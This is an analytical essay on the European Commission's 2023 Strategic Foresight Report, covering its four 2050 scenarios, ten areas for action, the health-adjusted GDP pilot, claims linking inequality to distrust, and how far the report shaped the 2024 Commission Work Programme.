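# The European Commission's 2023 Strategic Foresight Report: sustainability, wellbeing and strategic autonomy

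## What the report is and how it was made

The European Commission's *2023 Strategic Foresight Report* is a 20-page policy statement on the social and economic side of Europe's move to a climate-neutral economy, one with no net greenhouse gas emissions. The Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), adopted it on 6 July 2023 and addressed it to the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. The EU had already committed itself to climate neutrality by 2050, and the Commission had proposed many measures on energy, industry and nature to reach that goal. The report covers who will pay for the measures, who will do the work, and whether voters will support them. Its subtitle links these social questions to "open strategic autonomy", the EU's aim of acting independently in critical areas while staying open to trade and cooperation.

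The report is a communication. EU Monitor's reference page *Communication* explains that the Commission uses this type of document to evaluate policies, identify problems and outline future directions, but never to propose policy. Gaois, an Irish terminology site, defines a communication as a document with no legal significance. The report's ten recommendations, which the Commission calls areas for action, are therefore not binding. To turn any of them into law, the Commission would have to make a separate proposal.

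The Communication is official policy. It draws on a much longer advisory study, *Towards a Fair and Sustainable Europe 2050* (2023), by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. According to a disclaimer at the front of the study, its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

Both are part of strategic foresight, which is structured thinking about several possible futures to inform present decisions, not to predict. According to the European Commission, its Secretariat-General coordinates this work across departments and the JRC supplies the methods. One network links the Commission's departments, and another links the Member States, each of which names a "Minister for the Future". The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System also brings in Parliament and other EU institutions. In the present Commission, the Commissioner for Intergenerational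 Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport has political responsibility for foresight.

The 2023 report was the fourth in an annual series. In the 2020 report, the Commission drew lessons about resilience from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 it looked at the long-term trends, from climate to demography, that affect the EU's freedom to act up to 2050. The 2022 report covered how the "twin transitions", the Commission's name for the green and digital transformations, help and obstruct each other. The JRC's work for that report identified 14 requirements for the transitions to succeed, and the 2023 exercise covered the social and economic ones in more depth.

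### From scenarios to a policy text

The work ran from September 2022 to June 2023. A team at the Joint Research Centre (JRC) began by drafting four scenarios of a climate-neutral EU in 2050. The JRC explains in an annex that the team adapted two existing sets of scenarios, one from its own 2015 study of the sustainable economy and one from a European Environment Agency project. The team arranged the four scenarios along two axes. One runs from a collaborative society to a competitive one, and the other depends on whether governments manage to combine taxes, rules and spending into broad policy mixes that support sustainability. For each scenario, the team described the same six kinds of conditions (social, technological, economic, environmental, political and geopolitical) so that readers can compare the four futures on each.

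On 24 and 25 November 2022, the team presented the draft scenarios at a workshop of experts from the Commission, EU agencies, universities, think tanks, employers and unions, and civil society. The participants checked the scenarios and began backcasting, which means working backwards from an imagined future to the steps that would lead to it. They used the "X-curve", a diagram of two lines that cross somewhere between today and 2050. The falling line shows practices that Europe must phase out, such as fossil fuel subsidies, and the rising line shows new practices that must emerge, spread and become established. This work produced one pathway for each scenario.

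Participants in a second workshop, on 16 and 17 February 2023, validated and compared the pathways. They looked for areas that needed critical change in every pathway, even if the change differed, and ranked those areas by importance. For each area, they proposed concrete actions and said who should take them and when. JRC staff checked the results against current data and sorted them into four clusters: a new social contract, governance, people and the economy, and the EU's place in the world. These clusters form the core of the JRC study.

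The Commission then based its Communication on the study. It had also published a call for evidence and consulted Member States and other EU institutions. The two texts are less independent than the disclaimer might suggest, since the Secretariat-General's foresight team worked with the JRC throughout. But the Communication leaves out much of the study. It mentions the four scenarios only in its first footnote, without naming or describing them, so a member of the European Parliament who read only the official text would not learn what people in each future have to give up.

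### Four routes to 2050

In *Eco-states*, national governments drive the change. They withdraw subsidies from fossil fuels, restrict advertising for frequent flying and powerful cars, and shift taxes from labour towards capital, property and inheritance. They also try to change people's habits through schools, paid influencers and messages targeted with artificial intelligence. Inequality falls and public services are strong, but citizens have less personal freedom. They accept less living space and less long-distance travel, voting becomes compulsory, the state manages some media outlets, and the authorities monitor social data for signs of dissent. The Joint Research Centre expects little radical innovation under such central control.

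*Greening through crisis* describes a transition driven by shocks rather than a comparable plan. War, cyberattacks and broken supply chains push governments to hand power to the EU, which acquires an army, ends national vetoes and becomes a federal state in 2040. The EU goes green mainly to depend less on hostile suppliers. Security takes priority, and growth, world trade and the quality of social services suffer as a result. Few citizens take part in European politics. The EU's green policies achieve climate neutrality only because outside shocks also cut production and consumption.

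In the *Green business boom* scenario, companies take the lead. Resources become scarce and expensive, and governments tax pollution but leave the choice of technology to the market, so firms find ways to make money while using less. Transport, steel and construction become greenhouse gas neutral by 2035. This scenario has the most innovation and the least sacrifice of material comfort, at least for those who can pay. But society becomes less equal as private providers take over many public services, access to the best education and health care depends on income, and people partly have to buy their own protection against heat or floods. Large corporations have a strong hold on political decisions, and corruption exists at most levels of government.

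In the last scenario, *Glocal eco-world* (from "global" and "local"), national governments cannot handle a run of climate disasters, so citizens organise food, energy and care in their own towns and cooperatives. The standard working week falls to 30 hours at most by 2035, local democracy flourishes and nature gains legal rights. In exchange, people accept a lower material standard of living. National pensions and health care deteriorate as tax revenue shrinks, treatment for serious and rare illnesses becomes harder to get, and the EU loses influence abroad. A large part of the cut in emissions again comes from the economy being much smaller.

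### What the design rules out

All four scenarios end with climate neutrality in 2050. The JRC team fixed that outcome before writing them and varied only the society around it. Such scenarios, which specialists call normative, describe a future chosen in advance and so serve as an argument for the actions that would bring it about. The team also assigned no probabilities, because it considered the uncertainties over 30 years too great for any figure to mean much. Readers therefore cannot use the study to judge whether *Eco-states* is likelier than *Glocal eco-world*, or whether any of the four is likely.

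Holding the environmental result constant is sound because it makes the social differences easier to see and lets readers ask which kind of climate-neutral Europe people would prefer to live in. Backcasting also needs an end point to work back from. The Joint Research Centre is open about the assumption and insists that the transition is not a given, even environmentally.

But the JRC had other scenarios available. In June 2023 it published its "reference" scenarios of the EU's position in the world in 2040, developed with help from more than 100 experts (Vesnic Alujevic, Muench and Stoermer, 2023). The Commission's own scientists describe all four, called Storms, End Game, Struggling Synergies and Opposing Views, as distinct and plausible. The JRC team whose study fed into the report did not use them because, according to a footnote in the study's annex, the EU is on track for climate neutrality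 in only one.

This affects how far the recommendations can be relied on. The European Commission describes foresight as a way to stress-test policies under different futures, and EU Policy Lab's *Reference Foresight Scenarios* (2023), a JRC article, presents the reference set as a help in making policy futureproof. Scenarios in which the main goal is always met allow only part of such a test. They can show that a measure would be useful in several ways of reaching the goal, but not whether it would still be worth its cost if the EU were far behind in 2040, or which measures to save first if money ran out. In the Communication, the Commission does warn that weak democracies and public opposition could slow or stop the transition, but nobody worked through what Europe would then look like. Earlier scenarios in the series did not always assume success. The foresight study for the 2021 report,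 as the European Commission describes it, also had four scenarios, including one called "Retreat Inwards".

### Six challenges and ten areas for action

The first half of the Communication sets out six challenges, which are best read as a chain. Rivalry between the great powers is breaking up the old pattern of globalisation, so Europe can count less on foreign cooperation and supplies. It therefore needs a strong net-zero industry of its own, within an economy that aims at wellbeing as well as output. This takes a great deal of money at a time when an ageing population is straining public budgets. It also takes skilled workers, and a shortage of them already holds back investment at 85% of EU firms. If the costs fall on poorer households and regions, social cohesion weakens. Where people feel society is unfair, they lose trust in democracy and in the social contract, the understanding of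 what citizens, employers and the state owe one another. Without that trust, governments will struggle to carry out the rest of the programme.

The European Commission sets out ten areas for action in the report. It wants a new social contract with stronger social services, and wider access to jobs and training. It proposes to use the Single Market to build up net-zero industry, make production and consumption more sustainable, attract more private investment, and adapt taxes and public spending. It also wants economic indicators to take account of wellbeing, for instance through a GDP figure adjusted for how long people live. Abroad, it wants the EU to align its internal and external policies and make partner countries better offers. The other two areas are a stronger democracy, with more say for citizens, and "civil prevention", which means preparing for disasters.

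Much of this is existing policy, reworded as a commitment to "continue" it or take it "further". The Communication is also more cautious than the Joint Research Centre's study. The Centre names flights and combustion-engine cars as things whose advertising governments might ban, suggests taxes aimed at private jets and yachts, and reports a debate about personal carbon allowances. The Communication keeps only the first idea and makes it less specific: after "appropriate analyses", measures could include a ban on advertising the most environmentally harmful practices or services. Such caution is to be expected in a text that the whole Commission has to adopt, but it results in aims that almost everyone can agree on and few of the choices that the scenarios were built to expose.

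### The price of autonomy

The Commission bases its case for open strategic autonomy on recent experience. The pandemic showed how fragile global supply chains are, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed the risk of depending on a hostile energy supplier. The green transition could replace that dependence with new ones, on the raw materials, batteries and microchips that clean technology needs. The Commission therefore wants Europe to produce more of the essentials itself and buy the rest from a wider range of suppliers.

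The European Commission estimates that meeting its climate and energy goals will require over EUR 620 billion a year in additional investment. Closing the EU's investment gap in digital technology would take at least another EUR 125 billion a year, according to a 2020 estimate. The EU budget provides EUR 578 billion for climate-related spending over 2021–2027, or about EUR 83 billion a year. The Commission therefore insists that private investors must supply by far the greatest part of the money, and it is interested in Europe's surplus savings, which have averaged almost EUR 300 billion a year over a decade. These savings would cover less than half of the additional green investment needed each year, and the lack of a true single market for capital makes it hard to direct them into European projects.

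Making clean technology in the EU, the industrial side of strategic autonomy, appears to need little investment compared with the transition itself. The Commission cites a separate figure of EUR 92 billion for this manufacturing over 2023–2030 as a whole. But this figure leaves out the higher prices that buyers may have to pay. The Joint Research Centre expects that in many sectors supply chains built for resilience will cost more than those built for efficiency, and that consumers may pay the difference.

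The EU produces only 6.9% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so even eliminating them would do little for the climate unless other countries cut theirs too. Several emerging economies already see the EU's green rules as barriers to their own development, and every step the EU takes towards self-sufficiency risks confirming that view. Such steps can also hurt the EU directly by provoking retaliation and making the imports it needs for the green transition scarcer.

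The Joint Research Centre (JRC) cites trade models that estimate how much openness is worth. Without global value chains, in which production is spread over several countries, welfare would fall everywhere, by 3.3% in the United States and by 68% in Luxembourg. Small economies that trade a great deal, including many EU members, have the most to lose. Poor countries are also exposed. If rich economies generally brought production home, 52 million people could be pushed into extreme poverty, mostly in Sub-Saharan Africa. If the break were limited to electronic equipment, the global loss would stay below 2%. The 68% is an outer limit, since nobody in the Commission proposes to abolish international supply chains, and the 2% figure comes from a different model and is a world average, which can hide much larger losses in single countries. Still, the gap between the two is wide enough to support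 the JRC's advice to proceed sector by sector, and only after thoroughly assessing what is strategic and what can feasibly move.

The Communication includes none of these welfare estimates. It acknowledges that shorter supply chains may burden public budgets, the environment and jobs in exporting industries, and it combines tougher trade instruments with new partnership agreements and continued work in the World Trade Organization. It does not offer a test for deciding when a dependency is dangerous enough to be worth ending. Its examples of strategic sectors extend well beyond electronic equipment to health, food, digital technologies, energy, space and water.

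## Wellbeing, the social contract and democracy

If Europe pays for autonomy and climate neutrality through higher prices and heavy investment, many households will have less to spend, at least for some years. The Commission therefore has reason to look for measures of progress other than income. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what an economy produces in a year, but not how long people live, how evenly they share income or how much production damages nature. In the report, the Commission tries out one alternative, health-adjusted GDP, which adjusts GDP per person by the monetary value people place on how long they live.

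### Putting a price on longer lives

Benczur, Kvedaras and Preziosi (2023) set out the method behind this pilot in *Health-adjusted income*, a technical report for the JRC. They start from a survival curve, which shows the share of people still alive at each age. Their reference is the curve that the United Nations projects for the whole world in 2050, when life expectancy should be about 77 years. They then calculate the income that, combined with the reference curve, would leave people as well off as they are with their actual income and survival. Where survival is worse than the reference, the economists subtract from GDP per person the income people would give up to reach it. Where survival is better, they add the compensation people would want for falling back to the reference.

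With y for income and δ for the adjustment, they solve this equation:

v(y + δ) × A(reference) = v(y) × A(actual)

A is the number of years a person can expect to live, with each future year counting about 3% less than the one before. The other term, v, is the value of living for one year on a given income. Benczur, da Costa and colleagues (2024), in a presentation also called *Health adjusted income*, set v to zero at about $1.40 a day, the income at which they assume a person would be indifferent between being alive and dead. Above that level, v rises with income, but more and more slowly. The exact shape of this curve depends partly on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The economists apply an American estimate of this extra pay for 1990 to all four economies, including India and China.

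If a country has an income of $50,000 per person and its people can expect 5% more of these discounted years than under the reference curve, the equation gives an adjusted income of about $57,900, which is 16% higher. Small differences in survival have such large effects because the method puts a high value on life. *Beyond GDP and Life Expectancy* (Da Costa, 2025), a JRC working paper with almost the same settings, values a year of life in the EU at about three times the average annual income.

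The European Commission reports that the adjustment raises 2040 GDP by 15.5% for the EU, 12.0% for the United States, 11.7% for China and 1.3% for India. The EU's share of the four economies' combined GDP that year rises from 18.9% to 19.8%. Between 2000 and 2040, the EU's GDP per person grows by 1.57% a year with the adjustment and 1.33% without it.

Over 40 years, the faster of these growth rates adds up to 9.9% more growth (1.0157⁴⁰ ÷ 1.0133⁴⁰ ≈ 1.099). If the adjustment reaches 15.5% at the end, it must have been about 5% in 2000 (1.155 ÷ 1.099 ≈ 1.051). Benczur and colleagues describe the reference as almost the same as the EU in 2000, which would suggest an adjustment near zero. Discounting probably explains the difference. Under this method a death in childhood counts for far more than a death in old age, and the EU in 2000 probably had fewer early deaths than the world as a whole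 will have in 2050. The presentation gives slightly lower growth rates for the EU, 1.22% and 1.45%, but they also imply an adjustment of about 5% in 2000.

The same calculation for the other economies changes the picture.

| Economy | Adjustment in 2040 (European Commission) | Extra growth per year from the adjustment, 2000–2040 (Benczur and colleagues) | Implied adjustment in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
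| EU | +15.5% | 0.23 points | about +5% |
| United States | +12.0% | 0.18 points | about +4% |
| China | +11.7% | 0.40 points | about −4% |
| India | +1.3% | 0.45 points | about −15% |

Relative to income, the gains over the 40 years are nearly twice as large in China and India as in the EU, although the Commission's chart highlights the EU's larger adjustment in 2040.

Whether the adjustments to GDP are positive depends on the choice of reference. The economists also considered Japan in 2020, where life expectancy was almost 85 years, but preferred the world in 2050 because it "gives better visuals". Their more substantial reason was that a very high reference could overvalue years spent in poor health. With Japan as the reference, the adjustment would almost certainly have lowered GDP for all four economies, and the Commission would have had to present the EU's result as a loss.

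The EU also remains behind the United States when income is adjusted only for longevity. In the pilot, this adjustment improves the EU's relative position in 2040 by only about 3% (1.155 ÷ 1.12), while the income gap was about 30% in 2022. Da Costa finds a larger effect using a stricter reference, the lowest death rates observed anywhere in the world, which raises the ratio of EU to US income in 2022 from about 0.7 to 0.8. The EU overtakes the United States only when Da Costa also counts inequality in income and lifespan. With a mild aversion to inequality, the EU is ahead by 2022, and with a stronger one it is ahead in every year studied since 2000. The ranking therefore depends on a moral judgement about how much weight to give the worst-off.

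### From a pilot to a dashboard

The pilot was part of a larger Commission effort, under the seventh area for action, to develop "beyond-GDP" indicators and gradually build them into policymaking. The Commission's departments agreed to complement official statistics without changing the EU's national accounts, according to Benczur. Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues report that they started with more than 1,000 indicators from about 25 existing frameworks and cut them to 140, then to 50. The resulting dashboard covers wellbeing today, resources for future wellbeing, resilience, nature, inclusiveness and the quality of institutions.

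A dashboard of 50 indicators avoids having to put a price on clean air or friendship, but it gives no overall result, so the Joint Research Centre (JRC) also averages the indicators into indices. The EU does well on the index of current wellbeing, which rose by 9.5 points there between 2010 and 2023 but by only 1.2 in the United States, as Benczur, Cariboni and colleagues (2026) report in *A comparison of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing across the Atlantic*. Over the same years, GDP per person grew by 17% in the EU and 25% in the United States. According to the JRC, the United States also has about 30% more produced assets per person and a much higher score for resources for the future, and Americans still rate their lives slightly higher than Europeans do (6.72 against 6.58 out of ten in 2023). If the EU invests less, it may not keep its lead in current wellbeing.

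In its 2025 Strategic Foresight Report, the European Commission (2025) recommended using the dashboard, which it called "mature enough" for evaluating policies and for decisions on investment and reform. Yet a March 2026 seminar announcement from Luxembourg's statistics institute, STATEC's *European Commission's sustainable and inclusive wellbeing initiative* (2026), still described work on putting the results into practice as ongoing. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, found that the Clean Industrial Deal, the Commission's later plan for green industry, treats jobs mainly as a way to support growth and largely overlooks existing inequalities. It recommended that the body monitoring the deal's social effects add wellbeing indicators.

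The indicators may have more influence through the United Nations. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed the independent UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend a small set of measures that any country could use alongside GDP. The group published its report, *Counting What Counts*, in 2026. Benczur (2026), in *The Commission initiative on Sustainable and Inclusive Wellbeing*, finds that the group's proposed structure closely resembles the JRC dashboard and considers the EU ready to carry out the proposals.

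### From inequality to distrust

The Commission argues for a fair transition because unequal costs breed distrust and weaken public support. Climate change and higher energy prices hit poorer households hardest, since they spend a larger share of their income on food, heating and transport and have little savings. The Commission fears that people who feel left behind will turn to extremist or populist movements.

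The European Commission reports that in 2021 the richest fifth of people in the EU received 38.2% of all income and the poorest fifth 7.9%. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0% (everyone has the same income) to 100% (one person has all of it), was 52.2% before social transfers and 30.1% after them. Benefits and pensions removed about two-fifths of the measured inequality, which is a strong argument for protecting welfare states while budgets are under pressure. But the Commission does not separate pensions, which largely move income between age groups, from help for the poor.

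The Commission finds that inequality is falling between Member States but rising within them. Da Costa, who treats the EU as a single population, finds an overall decline between 2000 and 2022, from 0.22 to 0.18 on the Atkinson index, where 0 means full equality. Both can be true because poorer countries can catch up with richer ones while gaps widen within each country. Whatever the trend, 81% of Europeans think income inequality is too high.

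The next claim, that inequality leads to distrust, is much less certain. The Commission writes that inequality is "deeply linked" with lower trust and cites work by Lipps and Schraff (2021) on regional inequality and trust in institutions. This link is a correlation, and a third factor could explain it. When a region loses its main employer, for example, the lost jobs could both make its people poorer than their neighbours and reduce their faith in politicians. Distrust can also sustain inequality, since voters who distrust their government may refuse to pay the taxes that would reduce it. To show that inequality lowers trust, researchers would need to follow the same places over time and check whether trust falls after inequality rises, even where jobs and public services stay the same. The Communication contains no such evidence, although the Commission recommends social policy partly as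 a way to protect democracy.

Its other figures on democracy do not supply the missing evidence. In one survey, 47% of citizens agreed that their voice counts in the EU and 49% disagreed, but a single survey does not show a decline or a connection with income. The Commission also warns that the level of democracy enjoyed by the average person worldwide has fallen back to that of 1989, but that is weak evidence about Europe.

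Later surveys don't fit well with the argument that inequality erodes trust. In spring 2025, 52% of Europeans tended to trust the EU, the highest share since 2007, the European Commission reports. Among people aged 15 to 24, the share was 59%. Yet the 2023 report describes the young as the group most at risk of poverty, with less disposable income than earlier generations had at their age. If economic disadvantage led directly to distrust, young people should trust the EU less than older people do. Trust in the EU may have risen for other reasons, such as the war in Ukraine, and it is not the same as trust in national governments. Still, the figures suggest that inequality is at most one of several influences on trust.

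The Commission's claim about elections is also too broad. Citing a study from 2020, it describes a "consistent decrease" in turnout in many Member States, in both national and European elections. But EU-wide turnout in European elections rose from 42.6% in 2014 to 50.7% in 2019, which the Commission already knew when it wrote the report, and was again 50.7% in 2024. From 2019 to 2024, turnout fell in Italy and Spain but rose in Germany, so the claim may hold for some Member States. It may also hold for national elections, which these figures do not cover, but it is wrong as a general description of recent European elections.

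The report is more convincing on the last step, from unfairness to opposition. The Commission cites Jagers, Martinsson and Matti (2019) when it warns that people will resist green measures if governments ignore how the public perceives them. Such resistance doesn't require a general collapse of trust, since someone may believe in democracy and still vote against a fuel tax that costs commuters more than wealthy city-dwellers. Governments could therefore win support by compensating the people a measure hurts, without first restoring confidence in politics as a whole.

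### A welfare state for longer and less regular careers

The first area for action is a new social contract. The existing one dates from the mid-20th century, when governments designed social insurance around full-time, permanent jobs. The Commission calculates that 40% of working people now do "non-standard" work, which includes self-employment. Many of them have some social protection, but gaps in pensions or unemployment insurance can leave people poor in old age and discourage them from changing jobs or starting a company.

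The Commission proposes "social investment" throughout people's lives, meaning that governments spend on education, care and help with finding work so that people can earn a living and need less support later. It also wants better integration of migrants, close monitoring of the poorest households, and social protection that covers irregular work and new climate risks. It names fairness between generations as a guiding principle, because younger people will probably pay more into the welfare state than their parents did and get less out of it.

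The Joint Research Centre goes further in its study, calling for urgent action on inequality and for Europeans to understand wellbeing as quality of life and fairness "rather than only material wealth". It also accepts that sustainable lifestyles involve consuming less material and energy. In the Communication, the Commission instead promises economic growth that no longer depends on using more resources, which makes the new contract easier to offer because nobody has to accept less. The Commission also leaves most of the work to national governments, which it will "continue to encourage".

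Organisations representing workers and employers liked the direction but wanted more precision. AK Europa (2023), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, saw important points for workers but noted that the recommendations largely mirrored the EU's existing priorities. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and civil society, adopted its opinion, *Strategic foresight report 2023* (2024), by 154 votes to none with one abstention. The Committee backed the new social contract and asked for indicators that lead to concrete measures, including at local level. It also objected that the ten areas do not make clear where the EU should direct its money and effort first, and asked the Commission to assess which activities should no longer be priorities.

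This criticism applies especially to the social contract, because better pensions, childcare and training compete for the same public money as defence and green investment. The Commission had still not settled the matter in 2025, when it recommended that the EU "pursue reflection" on a new social contract.

### Citizens, platforms and disinformation

In the ninth area, the Commission wants citizens to have a greater role in debating and making policy, as a complement to elections. It also suggests that governments use foresight to work out who would gain and lose from a policy, including people not yet born. This is one of its more practical ideas, since it would expose unfair effects before a law takes effect. But the Commission does not specify how much weight citizens' recommendations should carry. If governments consult people on the transition and then ignore their answers, they may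 strengthen the belief that ordinary people have no influence.

The Commission also calls for more accountable social media platforms, support for independent media, and better tools against disinformation and foreign interference, along with proper enforcement. It leaves the details to separate legislation, including a package on the defence of democracy that it announced for later in 2023.

The Commission barely mentions artificial intelligence in this part of the report. In a passage on why much of the world has not sided with the West against Russia, it says that social media and "misleading uses of generative artificial intelligence" increasingly amplify propaganda and disinformation. It gives no evidence of the scale of this amplification and does not return to it in its recommendations on democracy.

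The Commission lists algorithmic bias, along with disinformation and group behaviour on social media, as something that amplifies polarisation and isolation. In a footnote, it defines biased algorithms as those whose results disadvantage certain groups, such as women or ethnic minorities, which is a definition of discrimination. An algorithm that unfairly rejects women's job applications is biased in this sense but does not polarise political debate, whereas a news feed that shows everyone the angriest posts may polarise debate without discriminating against anybody. The two problems need different remedies. Regulators can test the first system for unequal results, but for the second they need to know how a platform selects and ranks content. Because the Commission treats the two as one problem, it is unclear what it wants platforms to account for.

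The European Commission was more explicit in 2025, when it reported that 42% of young Europeans relied mainly on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube for news and warned that platforms' algorithms give priority to divisive content. It also judged that deepfakes and AI-generated fake news could already influence elections.

### Civil prevention

The tenth area for action extends protection beyond people's incomes to cover disasters. European countries already cooperate on civil protection, which mainly means responding to floods, fires and other emergencies. The Commission recommends adding "civil prevention" through better early warning systems, a stronger role for the EU's Emergency Response Coordination Centre as the link between crisis bodies, and more ways to finance disaster risk. After the disruption of the pandemic, it also wants to keep goods, services and people moving across borders during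 a crisis.

The economic case for prevention is good, at least for early warning systems. The Commission cites a World Bank estimate that every euro spent on them returns EUR 131 on average in avoided losses and other benefits. Other measures the Commission lists under prevention, such as sea walls or reserves of medicines, may return much less. But the losses are already large. Droughts cost the EU and the United Kingdom about EUR 9 billion a year, and river floods cost EUR 7.6 billion.

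Prevention also affects inequality. Insurance covers only about a quarter of climate-related catastrophe losses in the EU, and the Commission expects more frequent disasters to make it unaffordable for some households. Wealthier people can pay to move or rebuild, while poorer people depend on the state. The European Economic and Social Committee fully supported civil prevention but regretted that the Commission had not mentioned an "EU Blue Deal", a comprehensive strategy to secure Europe's water supply.

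## How the report fed into the Commission Work Programme

A communication has little effect until the Commission acts on it. The Commission announces most of its major proposals in the Commission Work Programme, a plan for the coming year that it normally publishes in October. It uses the programme to tell the public, Parliament and the Council which new initiatives it will present, which pending proposals it will withdraw and which existing laws it will review (European Commission, 2023). An annex lists a target date and usually a legal form for each new initiative, though the Commission can change both.

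Much of the work programme's content comes from the Commission's President, Ursula von der Leyen. At the start of each five-year term, she publishes political guidelines and sends every commissioner a mission letter with specific tasks. Each September she adds new ideas in her State of the Union speech. *Commission work programme* (2025), a European Commission factsheet, lists these three sources, and the 2026 programme adds consultations with Parliament and the Member States. Neither list includes foresight, but when the Commission presented the 2023 report, it stated that its foresight reports "inform the Commission's priorities, work programme and multiannual programming".

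Both accounts can be correct. The report may influence the programme indirectly, if the people who write the guidelines and speeches have read it. The European Commission says officials can also use foresight later, under its "better regulation" rules for preparing laws, to define a problem or test a draft against several possible futures. That could improve a proposal without showing in the work programme, which may list only the proposal's title and a date.

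### From July to November 2023

The report was well timed to influence the 2024 programme, coming out two months before the State of the Union speech and just over three months before the Commission adopted the programme. National ministers discussed it only over lunch at the General Affairs Council on 10 July, joined by Maroš Šefčovič, the Commission Vice-President then in charge of foresight. The formal agenda covered the EU's long-term budget and the rule of law, according to the Council of the EU's background note *General Affairs Council* (2023). The ministers wanted to provide input for the EU's heads of state and government, according to Agence Europe's *Strategic Foresight Report, EU ‘General Affairs’ Council aims to provide input* (2023).

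Those leaders met informally in Granada, Spain, on 6 October. The European Commission expected the report to inform their discussion, together with foresight work led by Spain, which held the Council presidency. Spain and other Member States had studied Europe's dependencies in energy, digital technology, health and food, according to a note in the report (European Commission, *Annexes to COM(2023)376*, 2023). Even if the leaders drew on foresight in Granada, it would be hard to tell whether it came from the report or from the Spanish-led work, which was narrower and came from the government hosting the meeting.

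The Commission adopted the 2024 work programme on 17 October. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System, the EU institutions' shared foresight network, held its annual conference on 14 November, too late to affect the programme. The organisers also planned to discuss at the conference the network's own report on global trends, due in 2024.

### The 2024 work programme

The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2024* (2023) does not mention the report or strategic foresight. Neither does *Annex I*, which lists the new initiatives, nor the three annexes that follow it. The programme does cite another Commission paper, the March 2023 communication on long-term competitiveness, as the source of the goal of cutting companies' reporting burdens by 25%. It also mentions a forthcoming report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister.

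The 2024 programme had little room for new ideas. European elections were due in June 2024, and the Commission calculated that it had already delivered over 90% of what von der Leyen had promised in 2019. It therefore planned only "a limited number of new initiatives". The programme's annex of new initiatives has 18 entries, of which 12 are purely non-legislative, such as strategies and recommendations, and only one, a space law, is purely legislative. The list of older proposals still waiting for agreement has 169 entries. A report that recommended action in ten broad fields would have struggled to influence such a limited programme.

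The report may have influenced a measure that does not cite it, so two further tests are useful. The first is whether the measure matches a recommendation in the report. A match can have another cause. For example, a bad drought may lead foresight experts and environment officials to write about water independently. The second test is whether the Commission announced the measure before July 2023. If it did, the report cannot be the origin, but a later announcement does not prove that the measure came from the report.

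| Measure | Match with the report's recommendations | Announced before July 2023? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water resilience initiative | Close | Apparently not; listed as new in October 2023 | Influence is possible |
| 2040 climate target | General aim only | Yes, a 2021 law required a proposal | The report was not the origin |
| Defence of democracy package | Close | Yes, in September 2022 | The report repeated an existing plan |
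| Single Market Emergency Instrument | Close | Yes, proposed in September 2022 | The report repeated an existing plan |
| Supercomputers for AI start-ups | Weak | No, announced in September 2023 | Little sign of influence |
| Social partner summit | Close on skills, absent on AI | No, announced in September 2023 | Influence is possible but unproven |

Water resilience is the best candidate for a proposal that passed from the report into the work programme. In the report, the European Commission calls for "large-scale action" on water resilience, including less pollution, better governance and appropriate pricing. Three months later, its work programme included an initiative with almost the same name, but the emphasis had moved from how Europe uses and pays for water to securing access to it and dealing with floods and shortages. Others were also pressing for action at the time, including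 the European Economic and Social Committee with its proposed Blue Deal. The Commission scheduled the initiative for the first quarter of 2024 but did not adopt its water strategy until June 2025.

The Commission would have had to propose a 2040 climate target even without the foresight report. The European Climate Law of 2021 required it to do so within six months of the first worldwide review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which took place in late 2023.

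The report describes the defence of democracy package as forthcoming. Von der Leyen had promised it in her 2022 State of the Union speech, and the Commission adopted it in December 2023. It is missing from the new initiatives for 2024 because it belonged to an earlier programme. The Single Market Emergency Instrument, meant to keep goods, services and people moving in a crisis, was already before Parliament and the Council when the Commission recommended it in the report. Citizens' panels, another form of participation that fits the report well, had also met already, on food waste, virtual worlds and learning abroad.

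Von der Leyen announced the other two measures in her speech of 13 September 2023. One was to let AI start-ups use the EU's supercomputers. The report recommends easier access to EU funding for start-ups and international agreements on technologies such as AI, but neither is a plan to share computing power. The 2024 programme presents the measure as a way to support European innovation as AI advanced at "tremendous speed". AI's rapid progress in 2023 explains the measure better than the report does, because the report is about the social side of the green transition.

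The other was a summit with the social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions) at Val Duchesse, a château in Brussels, to discuss labour and skills shortages and artificial intelligence. The Commission planned it with Belgium, which was about to take over the Council presidency. The shortages are a central concern of the report, and its eighth area for action calls for close cooperation with employers and better forecasts of the skills Europe will need. That area does not mention AI. On this subject the work programme was more forward-looking than the foresight report, although the report was meant to look decades ahead.

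### The Commission's own evidence

The European Commission credits foresight with inspiring specific policies, including more attention to resilience in the European Semester (the yearly review of national economic policies) and support for the European Chips Act and the Critical Raw Materials Act, two laws to strengthen supplies of microchips and minerals. None of these can be an effect of the 2023 report, since the Commission had proposed both acts by March 2023. They could still reflect earlier reports in the series. Von der Leyen announced the Chips Act in September 2021, a week after the Commission published a foresight report on Europe's capacity to act. But carmakers around the world were then halting production for lack of chips, so the Commission could see the problem without foresight work.

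The Commission does not explain what foresight changed in either act. To find out, an auditor could compare drafts from before and after officials received the foresight findings, and interview the people who revised them. The auditor could also check whether impact assessments that used scenarios led to different choices from similar ones that did not. The wording of published programmes can only rule out some claims of influence.

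Each foresight report's effect on the next is clearer. In 2022 the Commission recommended new ways to measure progress beyond GDP, and it followed up with the pilot in 2023 and support for the dashboard in 2025. This work continued across three reports and two Commissions, although mostly among the people who produce foresight.

### Competitiveness takes over

Von der Leyen's second Commission took office in December 2024 and based its 2025 programme on its new guidelines and the mission letters. Some of the report's themes appear in the programme. According to European Interest's *2025 Commission’s work programme envisions a competitive, prosperous and secure EU*, it included a Preparedness Union Strategy, an EU stockpiling strategy and a Critical Medicines Act to secure essential supplies, as well as a "Union of Skills" and a new action plan on social rights. The first three are close to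 the report's idea of civil prevention, and the Union of Skills corresponds to its eighth area for action.

The Commission's preparedness initiatives came after the 2023 report, but they have a more obvious source. In October 2024 Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, delivered a report on civil and military preparedness that von der Leyen had personally requested. The war in Ukraine had already made the subject urgent. The 2023 report was at most an early influence on these initiatives.

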